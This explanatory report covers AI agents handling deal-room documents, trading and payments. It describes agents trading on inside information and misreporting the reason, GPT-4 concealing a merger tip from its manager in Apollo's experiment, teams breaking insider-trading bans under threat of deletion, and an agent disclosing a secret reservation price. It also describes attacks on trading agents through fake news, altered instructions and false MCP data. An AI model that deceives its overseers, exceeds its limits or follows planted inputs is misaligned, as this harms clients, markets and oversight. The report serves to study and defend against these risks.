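3. The relevant excerpts go to the model, with metadata about where they came from.
4. The model writes a list of the contracts, citing the source files.
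5. A data pack skill arranges the results in an Excel workbook. Anthropic's *Six skills for financial service professionals* gives financials, customer lists and contract terms as its usual contents.
6. Another skill drafts the memo for the bidder's investment committee, and a senior colleague reviews it.

The third step sends parts of the documents to a model, although Datasite advertises that documents never leave its platform and deliberately left document download out of the connector. Datasite's *What information is passed to the AI model?* acknowledges this and promises only that full document sets stay on the platform. By the fifth step, a workbook of customers and their contract terms may be on the associate's laptop, where the room's view-only setting has no effect. She could have copied the same details by hand, but that would have taken days, and she would probably have copied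 less.

The reviewer also needs to know what the search missed. If the agent finds nine contracts with the clause, there may be a tenth that it failed to match, or one in a folder that this bidder can't open. Anthropic reported at the May launch that Claude Opus 4.7 scored 64.37 percent on Vals AI's Finance Agent benchmark. That score is low enough to justify checking the list against the contracts, although the benchmark does not measure diligence in a particular deal room and the score predates Anthropic's newer models.

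### Copies that outlast access

Suppose the bidder then drops out and the administrator closes its access. Several copies of the material may remain.

| Copy | Who holds it | What happens when the bidder's access ends |
|---|---|---|
| Search index | The room's provider | The bidder can't query it, but it remains while the project is open |
| Excerpts and answers in chat history | The bidder's AI provider | They stay until the account's settings or a user deletes them |
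| Notes in the agent's memory | The bidder | They stay until somebody deletes them |
| Spreadsheets and memos | The bidder | They stay, often in several versions |
| Content in a connected legal or research tool | The bidder or the tool's provider | It depends on what the tool has stored |
| Logs | The room's provider and the bidder | They stay, because their purpose is to keep a record |

The room's provider controls retention of its own copies fairly well. Datasite's *Data privacy, security, and compliance FAQs* states that Blueflame keeps customer data for the duration of the project and permanently deletes it when the project closes. The AI companies behind Datasite's own features keep neither prompts nor responses. However, Anthropic's *Claude for the financial industry* states that each firm configures its own audit logs and custom data retention, so the seller would have to ask the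 bidder which settings apply to excerpts that reach the bidder's own Claude account.

Connectors give AI tools a live connection to the deal room, which avoids the leftover copies that bulk uploads create. Legora, which makes AI tools for lawyers, points out that applying AI to a deal used to mean moving files into a separate environment, with its own permissions and a second copy of the files. But Harvey, a competitor, describes documents and updates flowing from Intralinks deal rooms into its Assistant, Vault and Word add-in. A seller would want to know whether ending the connection also removes the material already transferred.

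A court can prevent a provider from keeping its promise to delete data. Euronext reports that a US court ordered OpenAI in 2025 to preserve output it would otherwise have deleted, including users' deleted chats. Business accounts with zero-retention terms were exempt. Euronext sells a competing product and so has an interest in telling the story, but the order is a good reason to prefer a provider that never stores the text over one that promises to delete it.

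A bidder that has to certify that it has destroyed confidential material can't rely on losing access to the deal room. Somebody has to find the chats, notes and workbooks that contain it, which is much easier if the firm kept them in one place for each deal from the start.

### How one deal contaminates another

Leftover notes do the most harm when an agent works on more than one deal. Michael, Griswold and colleagues, in *When AI Models Access Nonpublic Information*, call this risk "cross-deal contamination", which can arise when agents put data from several active matters into a shared knowledge base.

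Suppose a bank is advising a family on the sale of its packaging company. The deal room contains a letter from the company's largest customer, a listed drinks maker, about its unannounced plan to close two bottling plants in the spring. The deal team's agent summarises the room and saves a note to the bank's knowledge base: "Largest customer closing two plants in spring. Expect lower volumes."

On another floor, a second team is advising a fund that wants to buy a glassmaker. An associate asks the same agent how secure the glassmaker's revenue is. The agent sees that the glassmaker supplies the drinks maker, searches the knowledge base for that name and finds the note. It replies that sales may weaken in the spring, when the drinks maker closes two plants. The associate puts this in the valuation, and the fund lowers its bid.

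Nobody on the second team has entered the packaging company's room. No permission check failed, just as none failed when the healthcare team's agent took in a client's draft results. The note was a new document and did not inherit the letter's restrictions. The bank has disclosed one client's confidential material to another, and the second team and the fund may hold inside information about a listed company that is not a party to either deal.

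Separating data by deal would have prevented this. Each deal gets its own index, memory and working folder, and the agent starts each session with credentials for one deal only. The associate's search for the drinks maker then returns only documents about the glassmaker. The restriction has to apply before the search runs. If the agent retrieves notes from both deals, the plant closures are already in the model's input and may influence the answer, even if the agent has been instructed to ignore them. Michael and colleagues, lawyers at Skadden, suggest dividing data by deal team, issuer, strategy or contractual restriction, and encrypting restricted data separately.

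Separating data by deal room is not enough if an agent can access several rooms. Datasite confines each search index to a single project, but it also sells Datasite Connect, which lets a firm use its chosen AI in every room it is authorised to enter. Intralinks also offers queries across data rooms, though customers can manage each AI application's access by deal. A banker on two deal teams could connect both rooms to one chat and pass every permission check.

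### What separation costs

A bank that separates everything loses much of the benefit of a shared agent. The glassmaker team can't ask it what the last ten sellers conceded on warranties, or which problems usually turn up in factories of that age. Intralinks' *The competitive advantage of cross-deal intelligence in M&A* argues that managing deals in isolation leaves buyer trends, risk patterns and benchmarks confined to single transactions. Intralinks has a reason to stress this loss because it sells a platform meant to combine such information, but bankers do sell their experience of earlier deals.

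Some firms will want to make their experience from past deals searchable. The connector described in Anthropic's *Metal* searches a firm's companies, deals and documents within each user's permissions. This protects confidential information as long as the permissions are right and people don't write conclusions from a restricted deal into an open record.

A compromise is to keep live deals apart and add material to a common library after each deal closes, once somebody has removed the names and checked the confidentiality terms. The checking takes time, and in a small industry removing the names may not be enough, because a reader who knows that only two glassmakers changed hands last year can probably guess which one a figure came from.

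### What the confidentiality agreement forbids

Correct permissions and separate databases don't settle what the user may do with a document. A fund that loses the auction for the packaging company may already own another packaging business. If the fund's agent uses prices from the deal room to set that business's prices, insider-trading law doesn't apply, because nobody has bought or sold a security. But the confidentiality agreement very likely forbids this, since such agreements usually allow the bidder to use the documents only to assess the purchase.

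Parties to a contract can agree to broader restrictions than those of insider trading law, which applies only to certain trades, on certain information, in breach of a duty. Michael and colleagues note that an NDA may prohibit using deal information to obtain any financial benefit. If a fund decides not to sell its shares in a listed company because of encouraging information in a deal room, that is generally not insider trading, but it could well count as a financial benefit under such an NDA.

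Under the mosaic theory, an analyst may combine public information with nonpublic details that are not material on their own. Language models are well suited to this work. But the theory does not cover details that came with restrictions on their use, and an agent that has combined a hundred details may be unable to show which came from a deal room.

To keep track of such terms, Michael and colleagues recommend an inventory of restrictions that records each data set's source, the limits on its use, the securities or strategies affected, the people and systems allowed access, and the date the firm received it. The date matters because old information is less likely to move a share price, although a contract may still restrict its use until the term ends.

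The inventory should also cover who may receive the material. Agreements often list the permitted recipients, such as the bidder's staff, lawyers and lenders. Whether that list includes an AI provider that processes excerpts depends on the wording, and many agreements now in force predate these connectors. A bidder should settle this with the seller before connecting an agent to the room.

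## Placing securities orders, purchases and payments

A securities order can take effect within seconds, whereas a leaked deal document does harm only once somebody uses it. The customer can undo an order only by trading again, perhaps at a worse price. Most of the banks described so far involve a person before an agent's order goes through. One large US broker lets its customers choose whether to require this.

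### Robinhood's accounts for agents

Robinhood (2026) opened its platform to customers' own agents on 27 May 2026. A customer connects an agent such as Claude or ChatGPT to the broker's MCP server, signs in on a desktop computer, opens a separate "Agentic" account and moves money into it. The agent can place orders only in that account. The service began as a beta test for shares only, with options, cryptocurrency and futures to follow.

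The agent's read access is much wider than its access to money. According to Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview*, a connected agent can see all the customer's Robinhood accounts, including account numbers, balances, positions, order history and watchlists. Robinhood told customers in its launch announcement that the agent has access only to the funds they deposit in its account. This is accurate about money, but a customer could easily assume it also applies to data.

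Agents trading through Robinhood preview an order "when appropriate", but an agent can trade without the customer's confirmation if she has told it to act without asking. This wording suggests that confirmation depends on the outside agent and the application running it, not on a check at Robinhood. If so, confirmation protects the customer less than the limit on which account the agent can trade in, which applies whatever the model does.

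The customer gets a notification whenever the agent trades, can watch a live feed of its activity, and can disconnect it with one tap. These features let her cut short a run of bad trades but do not prevent the first one. Robinhood itself warns that AI-driven strategies may be difficult to monitor or stop in real time.

Robinhood does not supervise, monitor or audit outside agents, and customers bear the risk of the orders those agents place. Yet it promises that its support team can review exactly what a customer asked the agent to do. When the agent runs on another company's servers, Robinhood would presumably see the tool calls but not the conversation that led to them. In a dispute, the customer may have to supply that conversation herself.

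Robinhood (2026) announced at its annual customer event that more than 150,000 customers had opened agentic accounts by 29 September 2026. That is about half a percent of the roughly 29 million customers reported in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (Roberts, 2026). Agents were using Robinhood's tools almost 30 million times a day, or about 200 times for each account. Roberts treats these uses as transactions, but requesting a share price also counts as a use. The figure does not show how many orders agents place, or how many of those orders customers approved.

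At the same event, Robinhood announced agents built into its own app. The customer names the agent, opens a dedicated account for it and picks a model from OpenAI or another leading AI company. Roberts reported that all customers would get access starting that week, but Robinhood described the agents as "coming soon" to eligible US customers. Setup includes a setting that requires approval for each trade. It is on by default, which is a safer starting point than the arrangement for outside agents.

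The customer can turn that approval setting off, and some planned features will give her a reason to. "Loops" will let an agent repeat an instruction around the clock, for example by looking for trades overnight, when she is asleep and can't approve them. In *Agentic AI in Retail Investing* (2025), the law firm Debevoise expects that even during the day, professionals will struggle to review an AI recommendation in the short time when the trade is worth most.

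### What the separate account protects

Suppose a customer has $80,000 in her other Robinhood accounts and puts $2,000 in the agent's account. If the agent misreads an instruction and buys the wrong shares, the $80,000 is unaffected, because the broker's software rejects the agent's orders in those accounts. As long as the agent only buys shares with cash, she can lose at most $2,000. That limit may not hold once agents can trade futures, where losses can exceed the deposit.

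The separate account does not protect her privacy. When the agent reads her balances and order history, they go to the AI provider and become subject to its terms. An agent that can also search the web or send email could pass them on to others. Anthropic found, for example, that Claude for Outlook could leak data through a search query.

The agent's separate account also does not limit what information influences its orders. An agent can read about a holding in one account and act on it in another, which can help the customer. If she sold a share at a loss last week, buying it back in the agent's account could cost her the tax deduction under US "wash sale" rules, and an agent that sees both accounts can avoid this. Robinhood's example of an agent checking an investor's portfolio for concentration in one sector also works better when the agent can see all the holdings. But if the customer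 has connected the same agent to her work email, it could base an order on her employer's secrets.

Robinhood's credit card for agents, launched on the same day, limits the agent to one virtual card and by default gives it no access to other account information. The trading service could have started the same way, with the agent reading only its own account until the customer granted it more access.

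### Other brokers and institutional trading

Roberts names eToro, Public and Coinbase as other firms that let customers connect agents through MCP. The broker Charles Schwab is more cautious. Digital Trends' *US banks want to block AI agents from moving your money* reports that Schwab plans MCP connections that let an outside model check balances and do research but not move money. IBTimes UK's *Unauthorized AI Agents Are Already Inside Bank Accounts* points out that this restriction comes from the permissions Schwab applies. MCP does not make a connection read-only, and Robinhood uses it for orders.

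Much less is public about institutional trading, where banks and funds trade for themselves or for large clients. The clearest accounts come from wealth management, where UBS and Morgan Stanley keep a person in charge of trading decisions. In October 2025, Debevoise said some financial firms were starting to test whether AI tools could research and select investments on their own, which is still some way from placing the orders.

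None of these accounts describes a bank or fund whose agent enters orders without anyone's approval. Their absence is only weak evidence that no firm does this, because trading firms have good reasons to keep their methods private. Conventional algorithms have placed orders automatically for decades, so a report of "autonomous trading" may not involve a language model. Establishing that an institution uses agents this way would require knowing which system chose the trade, which system sent it and whether a person could stop it.

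Academic prototypes are easier to find. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026), a literature review that retained 40 papers, identified 15 systems that turn market data into executable trades. These systems show that researchers can build such agents, but they don't establish that any bank uses them with clients' money.

### How an order reaches the market

Suppose a customer asks her agent to buy $200 of Ford shares. At a typical US broker, the order would go through these steps:

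1. **Request.** The model produces a tool call containing the share's ticker symbol, the amount, the order type and the account. The application may show this to the customer for approval.
2. **Permission.** The broker's server checks the agent's token. If the agent has named an account in which it may not trade, the order fails.
3. **Account checks.** The broker checks that the account has enough cash and may hold this kind of investment.
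4. **Market access checks.** The firm that will send the order to an exchange compares it with its limits on credit, price and size.
5. **Execution.** The order trades, and the broker notifies the customer.

In the US, the market access rule (Rule 15c3-5), which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 2010, requires the fourth step. It applies to brokers and dealers that trade directly on an exchange or similar trading system, or that give customers such access. Retail brokers often pass orders to another trading firm, so the firm that applies these checks may not be the one whose app the customer uses.

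The rule requires automatic controls that act before an order enters the market. They must reject orders that would take a customer or the firm over a preset credit or capital limit. They must also catch likely mistakes, such as a price far from the market price, an unusually large order or a duplicate. Other controls must block orders for securities that the customer or firm is not allowed to trade and keep unauthorised people out of the trading system.

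With limited exceptions, the broker or dealer must have direct and exclusive control of these checks. It can't leave them to the customer's AI provider or rely on the model's output to confirm that an order is within the limits.

These checks address a kind of failure that predates language models. In August 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than 4 million orders in about 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 customer orders. Knight lost over $460 million, and the SEC fined it $12 million in 2013 for breaking the market access rule. An agent that misreads an error message and keeps resubmitting an order could cause the same problem on a smaller scale. A limit on duplicate orders or total credit would stop it without anyone needing to understand the model.

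### Why these checks cannot tell the reason for an order

Suppose two agents each place an order to buy 200 shares in the same listed glassmaker. One has read the company's published results, and the other has read a banker's email about an unannounced takeover bid. The orders have the same ticker symbol, quantity and price, and both are well within the credit limit. The software checks those details against its limits, so it passes both orders.

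A firm could require agents to attach a reason to each order for a reviewer to check later, but a model's written explanation may not reflect what led it to place the order. For example, an agent could cite a company's published results when it had placed the order because of an email.

Trading software can use a restricted list to refuse every order in a listed security, regardless of the reason for the order. This works only if someone has already listed the security. A bank can list securities involved in its own deals, but a retail broker usually doesn't know what a customer's employer is negotiating, so it can't do the same for the customer's agent. Controlling what an agent can read before it trades is more reliable.

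Checks on order size and credit can also miss a series of poor decisions, because they mainly protect the broker and the market from unpaid trades and obvious errors. If an agent puts its whole account into one share, or makes hundreds of small trades in a month, each order may still pass.

### What happens when a trading agent's inputs are wrong

*TradeTrap* (Yan, Mei and colleagues, 2025), a study from Shanghai AI Laboratory, tested how two types of agent trade when somebody has tampered with the information they use. An "adaptive" agent chooses which tools to call and when to trade, while a "procedural" agent follows a fixed sequence of analysis, decision and order.

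Each agent started with $5,000 and could trade about 100 stocks from the Nasdaq-100 index. The researchers replayed market prices from 1 to 31 October, changed one input at a time and compared the results with those of an agent whose inputs they had not changed.

| What the researchers changed | Adaptive agent's return (untouched / tampered) | Procedural agent's return (untouched / tampered) |
|---|---|---|
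| News and social media posts, but not prices | 11.59% / 5.26% | Not given / 5.83% |
| The instructions used to make decisions | 7.81% / 0.89% | 0.91% / 0.57% |
| Stored records of past trades | 7.81% / 1.88% | 0.99% / -0.17% |
| The holdings reported to the agent | 7.81% / 9.83% | 0.91% / -61.02% |

Genuine news raised the adaptive agent's return from 7.81 to 11.59 percent but more than doubled the portfolio's volatility. Fake news about crises and breakthroughs then brought the return below what the agent earned with no news. Yan and colleagues describe the procedural agent's 5.83 percent return as close to its normal result. However, its unmanipulated runs in the other tests returned about 1 percent, so the experiment doesn't show how much the fake news affected it.

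Fake news is the easiest of these changes for an outsider to make, because it requires no access to the agent's software. It could matter for retail agents, since Robinhood plans to offer its in-app agents a data service that tracks emerging stories about thousands of stocks on social media. Someone who can generate enough posts about a stock may be able to influence what the agents buy.

In the second test, the researchers reversed key signals in the agent's instructions. They call this prompt injection, but it requires deeper access than hiding a sentence in an email. The adaptive agent went from 47 trades to 391 and at one point had 99.98 percent of its portfolio in one company's shares. With only $5,000 to trade, it could have made these trades in orders too small to trigger a broker's size limit.

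The largest loss came from false information about holdings. The researchers made the procedural agent's software report that the agent always held a certain share. The agent kept selling that share, and because the simulation allowed short selling (selling borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back more cheaply), it owed more and more shares. The market rose, and the account fell from $5,000 to $1,928.82, a loss of 61.4 percent, which is slightly more than the figure in the paper's table.

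The adaptive agent received the opposite error. Its software always reported a holding of zero, so it kept buying, and it made more money than the untouched agent because the share price rose. That is a good reason not to judge an agent by profit alone. The last row of the table doesn't show which design copes better, because the two agents received different false information.

A real broker would probably have stopped the procedural agent much earlier. On average, its positions were worth more than six times its capital, which an ordinary retail broker would not allow. A separate log held the correct holdings throughout the test, so a program that compared the agent's figures with that log before each order would have found the error without evaluating the trading strategy.

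In another test, Yan and colleagues connected the adaptive agent to an MCP server that supplied false prices showing that Microsoft and Apple shares had fallen by about 60 percent. The agent spent 78 percent of its cash on them. When the reported prices recovered the next day, it sold everything. A day later, it decided not to trade because its reasoning still counted nine Apple shares it had already sold. In a live market, an order to buy at the current price would have been filled at the true, much higher price, and the broker might have seen nothing unusual.

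These results are better evidence of how trading agents can fail than of how often they do. The test covered one month and left out trading fees and the gap between expected and actual prices. The tables give a single return for each condition, so a small difference, such as 0.91 percent against 0.57 percent, could be due to chance. Chance is a much less likely explanation for the jump to 391 trades and the 61 percent loss.

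### Company purchases and payments

For small purchases, a company can give an agent a virtual card, which is a card number with its own spending limit. With Robinhood's card, the customer sets the limit, chooses whether to approve every purchase and can delete the card at any time. In one of Robinhood's examples, a small business owner's agent buys the ingredients for a cake for no more than $50. The limit caps the loss, but the agent might still buy the wrong ingredients or choose a seller whose web page contains hidden instructions.

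Larger purchases usually need a purchase order. An employee requests the goods, a manager with enough authority approves the request, and the company sends the order to the supplier. Before paying, the accounts department compares the invoice with the order and the delivery record. An agent can do much of this work, including comparing quotes and finding invoices that don't match.

Making different people responsible for different steps of a purchase helps protect a company from fraud. If one agent can add a supplier, approve an order and release the payment, a forged invoice in its mailbox could be enough to get money out of the company. The company can avoid this by giving the agent credentials for only one of these steps. It can also have an employee phone the supplier before anyone changes the supplier's bank details, and limit the total paid to each supplier over a period, so that splitting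 a purchase does not get around the limit.

Companies already give their banks mandates that set out who may use an account, limit spending and require a second approver. Theo Wasserberg, an executive at the financial technology firm Embat, wants agents to have digital versions of these mandates, according to ABC Money's *Dimon says JPMorgan will not let outside AI agents into customer accounts* (2026). A digital mandate would be safer than giving an agent someone's login.

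A company that requires a second approval for payments should check that its bank applies the requirement online. Wells Fargo's *Online Access Agreement* (May 2026), which also covers business customers, waives any two-signature requirement for electronic transfers. One authorised representative can therefore make a transfer alone, even if a cheque would need two signatures. The company's two-signature rule would not stop an agent using that person's login from doing the same.

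### Why an agent with a password looks like the customer

An agent that uses a bank's approved interface presents a token with its own permissions, but an agent with the customer's password logs in through the ordinary page with her username, password and, if she passes it on, the security code from her phone. The bank's software then starts the same session it would start for her.

An agent that uses a customer's bank login has all her permissions. The bank can't limit the agent to reading balances without limiting her too, and it records the agent's activity under her login. Hunton (2026), a law firm that advises banks, concludes that their systems can't distinguish such an agent from the customer.

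Financial firms can detect some agents. FDX's *Agentic AI, Open Finance, & Technical Standards* (2026), by an industry group that sets standards for sharing financial data, notes that an agent may visit an account more often and look at more of it than a person would. Schwab's chief executive, Rick Wurster, said his firm was blocking attempts by major agents in the "tens and twenties" each week. That count includes only the agents Schwab recognised. Even when a bank detects software, it may not know whether the customer or a thief is running it.

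### The banks' decisions of October 2026

In October 2026, several large US financial firms announced policies on customers' outside AI agents. Some blocked the agents, while others changed their terms to make customers responsible for what the agents do. Hunton's text counts four blocks and treats Wells Fargo as an exception, but its table shows only three blocks and one change of terms. The fourth firm to block agents may be Bank of America, which PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won't Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* groups with JPMorgan, Citigroup and Schwab.

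| Firm | Does it bar agents that log in as the customer? | Has it changed its terms? | What can outside agents still do? |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | Yes | Yes, with effect from 1 January 2027 | Read some data through services such as Plaid |
| Charles Schwab | Yes | No change reported by Hunton | Read data through connections Schwab is developing |
| Citigroup | Yes | Yes, in November 2026 | Read limited data through approved providers |
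| Wells Fargo | No general bar, but it may block particular tools | Yes, with effect from 24 November 2026 | Use the account at the customer's own risk |

JPMorgan blocks AI agents, which can prevent losses if the bank recognises the agent, and has changed its terms, which affects who pays for losses that still occur. The Paypers' *JPMorgan Chase blocks outside AI agents from accounts* (2026) reports that the bank does not let agents log in with customers' credentials and has set no date for allowing them to act in accounts directly. Under the new agreement, a customer who gives an agent access authorises everything it does. Realtid's *Bankerna* dates the change to 27 October, which may be when the bank published the new terms.

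Wells Fargo's *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026) tells customers that the bank may treat an agent's requests as their own. Hunton describes the full terms as stricter because they treat every transaction an agent starts as authorised by the customer. Realtid reports that customers must also withdraw the agent's access in time and keep proof that they did. A Wells Fargo spokesperson said customers can withdraw access outside the bank's systems, where the bank can't always see it. Elaine Duffus, a consultant at Wolters Kluwer, asked what happens if a customer can prove they told the agent to stop but it carried on.

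Wells Fargo already held customers responsible for people they let into their accounts, including for transactions the customers did not want. But under its May agreement, each of those people needs a separate username and password, and the customer can limit some of them to viewing the account. If an agent uses the customer's own password, the customer has similar liability without those limits.

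Citigroup's updated terms make customers responsible even if somebody hacks their AI agent, according to TechRadar's *Major US banks crack down on AI agent use by customers*. They do not cover the bank's own AI tools. PNC and Citizens have taken similar positions. Such terms can't override the law, however. Hill (2026) reports in *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* that lawyers expect agents' transactions to test consumer protection rules.

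The banks also have a commercial reason to keep these agents out. Many current accounts pay about 0.1 percent interest, and an agent could automatically move the money to an account paying 3.3 percent or more. Hunton cites an estimate that this could cost banks $47 billion a year. JPMorgan is testing its own tool, Smart Cash, that moves customers' money to earn more. The security concerns are still valid, since a password gives far more access than most tasks need, but the banks' commercial interest is a reason to look closely at whether they offer a safer alternative.

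Read-only access is only a partial alternative, because a customer who wants an agent to pay her bills still has a reason to share her password. FDX warns that if approved connections are too restrictive, agents may go back to using customers' logins. Bank of America's chief executive, Brian Moynihan, said in October that the bank was working with AI providers to ensure that a person authorises any money leaving an account, according to IBTimes UK's *US Banks Block AI Agents From Customer Accounts*.

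Meta, whose Muse assistant prompted much of the banks' concern, is developing a protocol called Poppy that lets personal agents identify themselves to companies. This would help a bank recognise an agent, but to approve a payment safely, the bank would also need to confirm which customer the agent was acting for and whether the customer had allowed that payment.

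## How inside information can end up in a trade

An agent that can read email, search a deal room and place orders could learn of a merger and buy the target's shares the same morning, without anyone asking it to. An invented case shows how this might happen and which permissions a firm would have to withhold to prevent it.

### A merger, a portfolio and one agent

Helen Marsh is a partner at a small investment firm that lends money for takeovers and runs a fund of listed shares. A large bank would put an information barrier between the two businesses, but Marsh works in both.

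Tarbeck, an engineering group, has secretly agreed to buy Corran, a listed pump maker, for $31 a share. Corran's shares trade at $22. Tarbeck has asked Marsh's firm to lend part of the money, and the two companies plan to announce the merger on Thursday.

Marsh's agent has delegated access to her mailbox and to the deal room where lenders review the papers. It can place orders of up to $250,000 for the fund without approval, and its instructions forbid insider trading. On Monday she asks it to improve the fund's return this quarter without adding much risk. The fund already holds some Corran shares, but she isn't thinking of Corran when she asks.

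The agent buys 10,000 more Corran shares at $22. On Thursday the price rises to $30, a little below the offer because the merger could still fail, and the fund has made $80,000 on those shares. The agent could have decided to buy because it read the merger agreement, learned of the merger from another agent, or inferred that a merger was coming.

### The agent reads the document

In the simplest version, the agent finds the merger agreement itself:

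1. **Finding a lead.** The agent searches Marsh's mailbox for each company in the fund. The search for Corran returns a colleague's message asking her to review the lending papers by Wednesday. Without permission to search email, the agent would have had no particular reason to look in the deal room.
2. **Opening the document.** It searches the deal room for Corran and gets an excerpt from the merger agreement with the price and the date. Without access to the deal room, it would have only the colleague's message, which suggests a deal but gives no terms.
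3. **Choosing the trade.** The model's input now contains a request for better returns, a ban on insider trading, and a likely gain of more than a third within three days. No permission applies at this step, so the outcome depends on the model.
4. **Placing the order.** The order costs $220,000, which is within the limit. Without permission to trade unapproved, the agent would have had to show the order to Marsh, who knows about the merger and should refuse.
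5. **Reporting.** The agent tells Marsh that it bought more Corran because the shares looked cheap. Removing its permission to send reports would not undo the trade.

Removing the permission in step 4 works no matter how the agent learned of the merger, while removing access to email or the deal room closes only one source. The firm could keep automatic trading in other shares by putting Corran on its restricted list as soon as Tarbeck asks for the loan.

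A restricted list can also reveal information. If the software refuses an order for shares in an unremarkable pump maker, the agent may infer that the firm knows something about the company, and buy shares in a rival that isn't on the list but that investors might see as the next takeover target. *Artificial Insider*, Manabat's law review article on AI and insider trading, cites a 2024 US ruling that found insider trading even though the defendant had not traded in his own company's shares.

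### Another agent passes it on

Suppose the firm has divided the work between a lending agent that can search the deal room and a portfolio agent that can trade, and neither has the other's access. Anyone reviewing either agent's permissions would probably approve them.

Every Monday the lending agent writes a summary in the partners' shared notes. This week's summary includes the line "Corran loan to be drawn after Thursday's merger announcement." The portfolio agent reads the notes to prepare for Marsh's request, finds that line and buys the shares.

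Blocking the lending agent from writing outside its own workspace could have stopped this before the order was placed, as could blocking the portfolio agent from reading the partners' notes. Keeping the portfolio agent out of the deal room made no difference, because it got the information from the notes.

*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) describes this kind of leak inside an organisation. Agents with access to legal or financial records can do their jobs correctly and still pass parts of those records to agents in other departments, if nothing limits how they use or share the information they need for a task.

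An agent may share confidential information even when its instructions forbid it. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) describes a simulated commercial lease negotiation between agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models. The seller's agent had explicit instructions not to disclose its reservation price, the worst price it would accept, to the buyer. But when it confirmed that it had filed the agreed terms, it included its internal analysis, which contained the reservation price of $350,000. The buyer's agent hadn't asked for this information, and the confirmation didn't require it.

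This is a single case, and the disclosure probably did the seller little harm in that negotiation because the two sides had already agreed on terms. The scoring is more worrying, because the filed documents passed every check and an automated judge gave the seller 9 out of 10 for how it handled disclosure. A firm that checked only whether its agents had completed the task would have counted this case as a success.

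Summaries can also remove the signs that a recommendation is based on inside information. If the lending agent had written only "positive on Corran this week", the portfolio agent would not have seen where the recommendation came from. This resembles contamination between deals, except that it ends in an order. A ban on insider trading would not help, because the portfolio agent could buy the shares without any sign that the ban applied.

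### The agent works it out

Now suppose nobody mentions the merger to the portfolio agent and it can't read the partners' notes. It can still see Marsh's calendar, her email and the news, and it finds three items across them. The last column gives an invented estimate of how much more likely each item would be if a bid for Corran were coming.

| What the agent finds | Ordinary explanation | Access that supplies it | How much more likely before a bid |
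|---|---|---|---|
| Marsh has met Corran's lawyers three times in two weeks | An ordinary loan | Calendar | 4 times |
| Compliance asks staff whether they own Corran or Tarbeck shares | A routine check | Email | 10 times |
| Corran postpones its annual meeting with investors | A clash of dates | Public news | 5 times |

Suppose the odds of a bid this month were 1 to 200 before the agent saw any of this. If the three items are independent, the agent can multiply those odds by 4, 10 and 5, which gives 200 to 200, or an even chance. If a bid would raise the share price from $22 to $30, and the price would otherwise stay the same, the expected gain is $4 a share, or 18 percent.

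Without access to email, the agent would miss the compliance message, and the odds would fall to 1 in 11. The expected gain would still be positive, at about 73 cents a share. Removing one source therefore lowers the expected gain but may not prevent the trade. To be sure of preventing it, the firm would have to remove either the agent's permission to trade without approval or all its nonpublic sources.

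Privacy researchers have studied the same problem. The survey *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026) uses "composition" for a disclosure that emerges only when someone combines two or more responses. It describes composition as the type of leak that controls on individual steps address least. Each of the agent's three lookups would pass a permission check, but no check covers the three together.

*The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (2025) describes the problem more formally. Several agents each hold different records that are harmless on their own, such as which customer has which ID number and which ID number bought which device. An attacker questions the agents in turn and reconstructs a secret that none of them revealed. At Marsh's firm, the agent combines the records without an attacker, because she asked it to find better investments.

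Some of the evidence may also be public. *Reading Is Not Leaking* (2026) treats both organisations and people as having a public record from which others can infer private facts, and measures the fraction of those facts that the record supports. An analyst could in principle guess the Corran merger from public sources alone, and good analysts try to. If the agent has also read Marsh's email, the firm faces the same problem of proof as with the mosaic theory.

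### The 2023 experiment

Whether an agent can make the Corran trade depends on its permissions, and whether it would do so after reading the merger agreement depends on the model. Jérémy Scheurer, Mikita Balesni and Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, published the best-known experiment on the second question in 2023 as *Large Language Models Can Strategically Deceive Their Users When Put Under Pressure*.

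Researchers gave GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, the role of "Alpha", an investment system at a fictional firm called WhiteStone. In the simulation, Alpha could research stocks, place trades and message colleagues. Manabat recounts that the researchers then put it under pressure in three ways. Alpha's manager wrote that the company was doing badly and needed better results. Alpha looked for promising trades at low or medium risk and found none. A colleague predicted a market downturn in the next quarter.

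Another employee then told Alpha about an unannounced merger and added that trading on this information was not permitted. Alpha had to choose whether to trade. If it traded, it had to report the trade to its manager and then answer questions about it.

GPT-4 sometimes bought the shares, concealed the tip when reporting the trade, and kept to its story when questioned. Its written reasoning usually recognised that the trade was unethical and illegal, weighed the risks, and justified it anyway. It did not do this in every run, even though the researchers had been looking for a situation that would produce misconduct. *DECEPEVAL* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) lists the experiment's scale as 300, with one task and one scenario. The experiment examined one situation closely and does not show how trading agents behave in general.

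The researchers also varied the pressure and the model's standing instructions. One version told Alpha to be honest, obey the law, never trade on material nonpublic information, and ask its manager when in doubt. At the other extreme, Alpha had permission to cheat, lie and break laws for profit. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, points out that changing the instructions substantially altered the probability of the trade, even with the same market opportunity and pressure to perform.

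The experiment with GPT-4 showed that a model trained to be helpful, harmless and honest could trade on a tip and then lie about it without being told to do either. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so the results aren't evidence of how often a current model would do this.

### The same scenario with teams of agents

In *When Agents Collude*, Onyame, Zhou and colleagues (2026) reused the WhiteStone scenario. They counted the runs that ended in a trade based on the tip and also measured the lying that followed. The public recommendation in the scenario was to hold the shares, so an agent relying on public information alone had little reason to buy.

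The researchers compared a single agent with a team of three, in which "Maya" gathers information, "Noah" recommends a strategy, and "Elena" makes the decision and reports to the manager. The team's handoffs resemble the lending agent's note to the portfolio agent, although Elena can see everything the other two wrote. The researchers tested seven models under four sets of instructions and five kinds of pressure, running each combination 100 times, for a total of 14,000 runs with the single agent and 14,000 with the team.

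Single agents traded on the tip in 35.4 percent of runs and teams in 68.2 percent. The gap was widest when the scenario threatened layoffs, the closure of the business and the agent's own replacement or deletion:

| Instructions (under threat of closure) | Single agent trades | Team trades |
|---|---|---|
| Obey the law and never trade on inside information | 10% | 91% |
| Manage the portfolio | 32% | 97% |
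| Maximise returns | 46% | 98% |
| Maximise profit, by illegal means if necessary | 77% | 96% |

The first row is the most relevant to a firm like Marsh's. A single agent broke an explicit ban in one out of ten runs, while a team of agents running on the same models broke it in nine out of ten.

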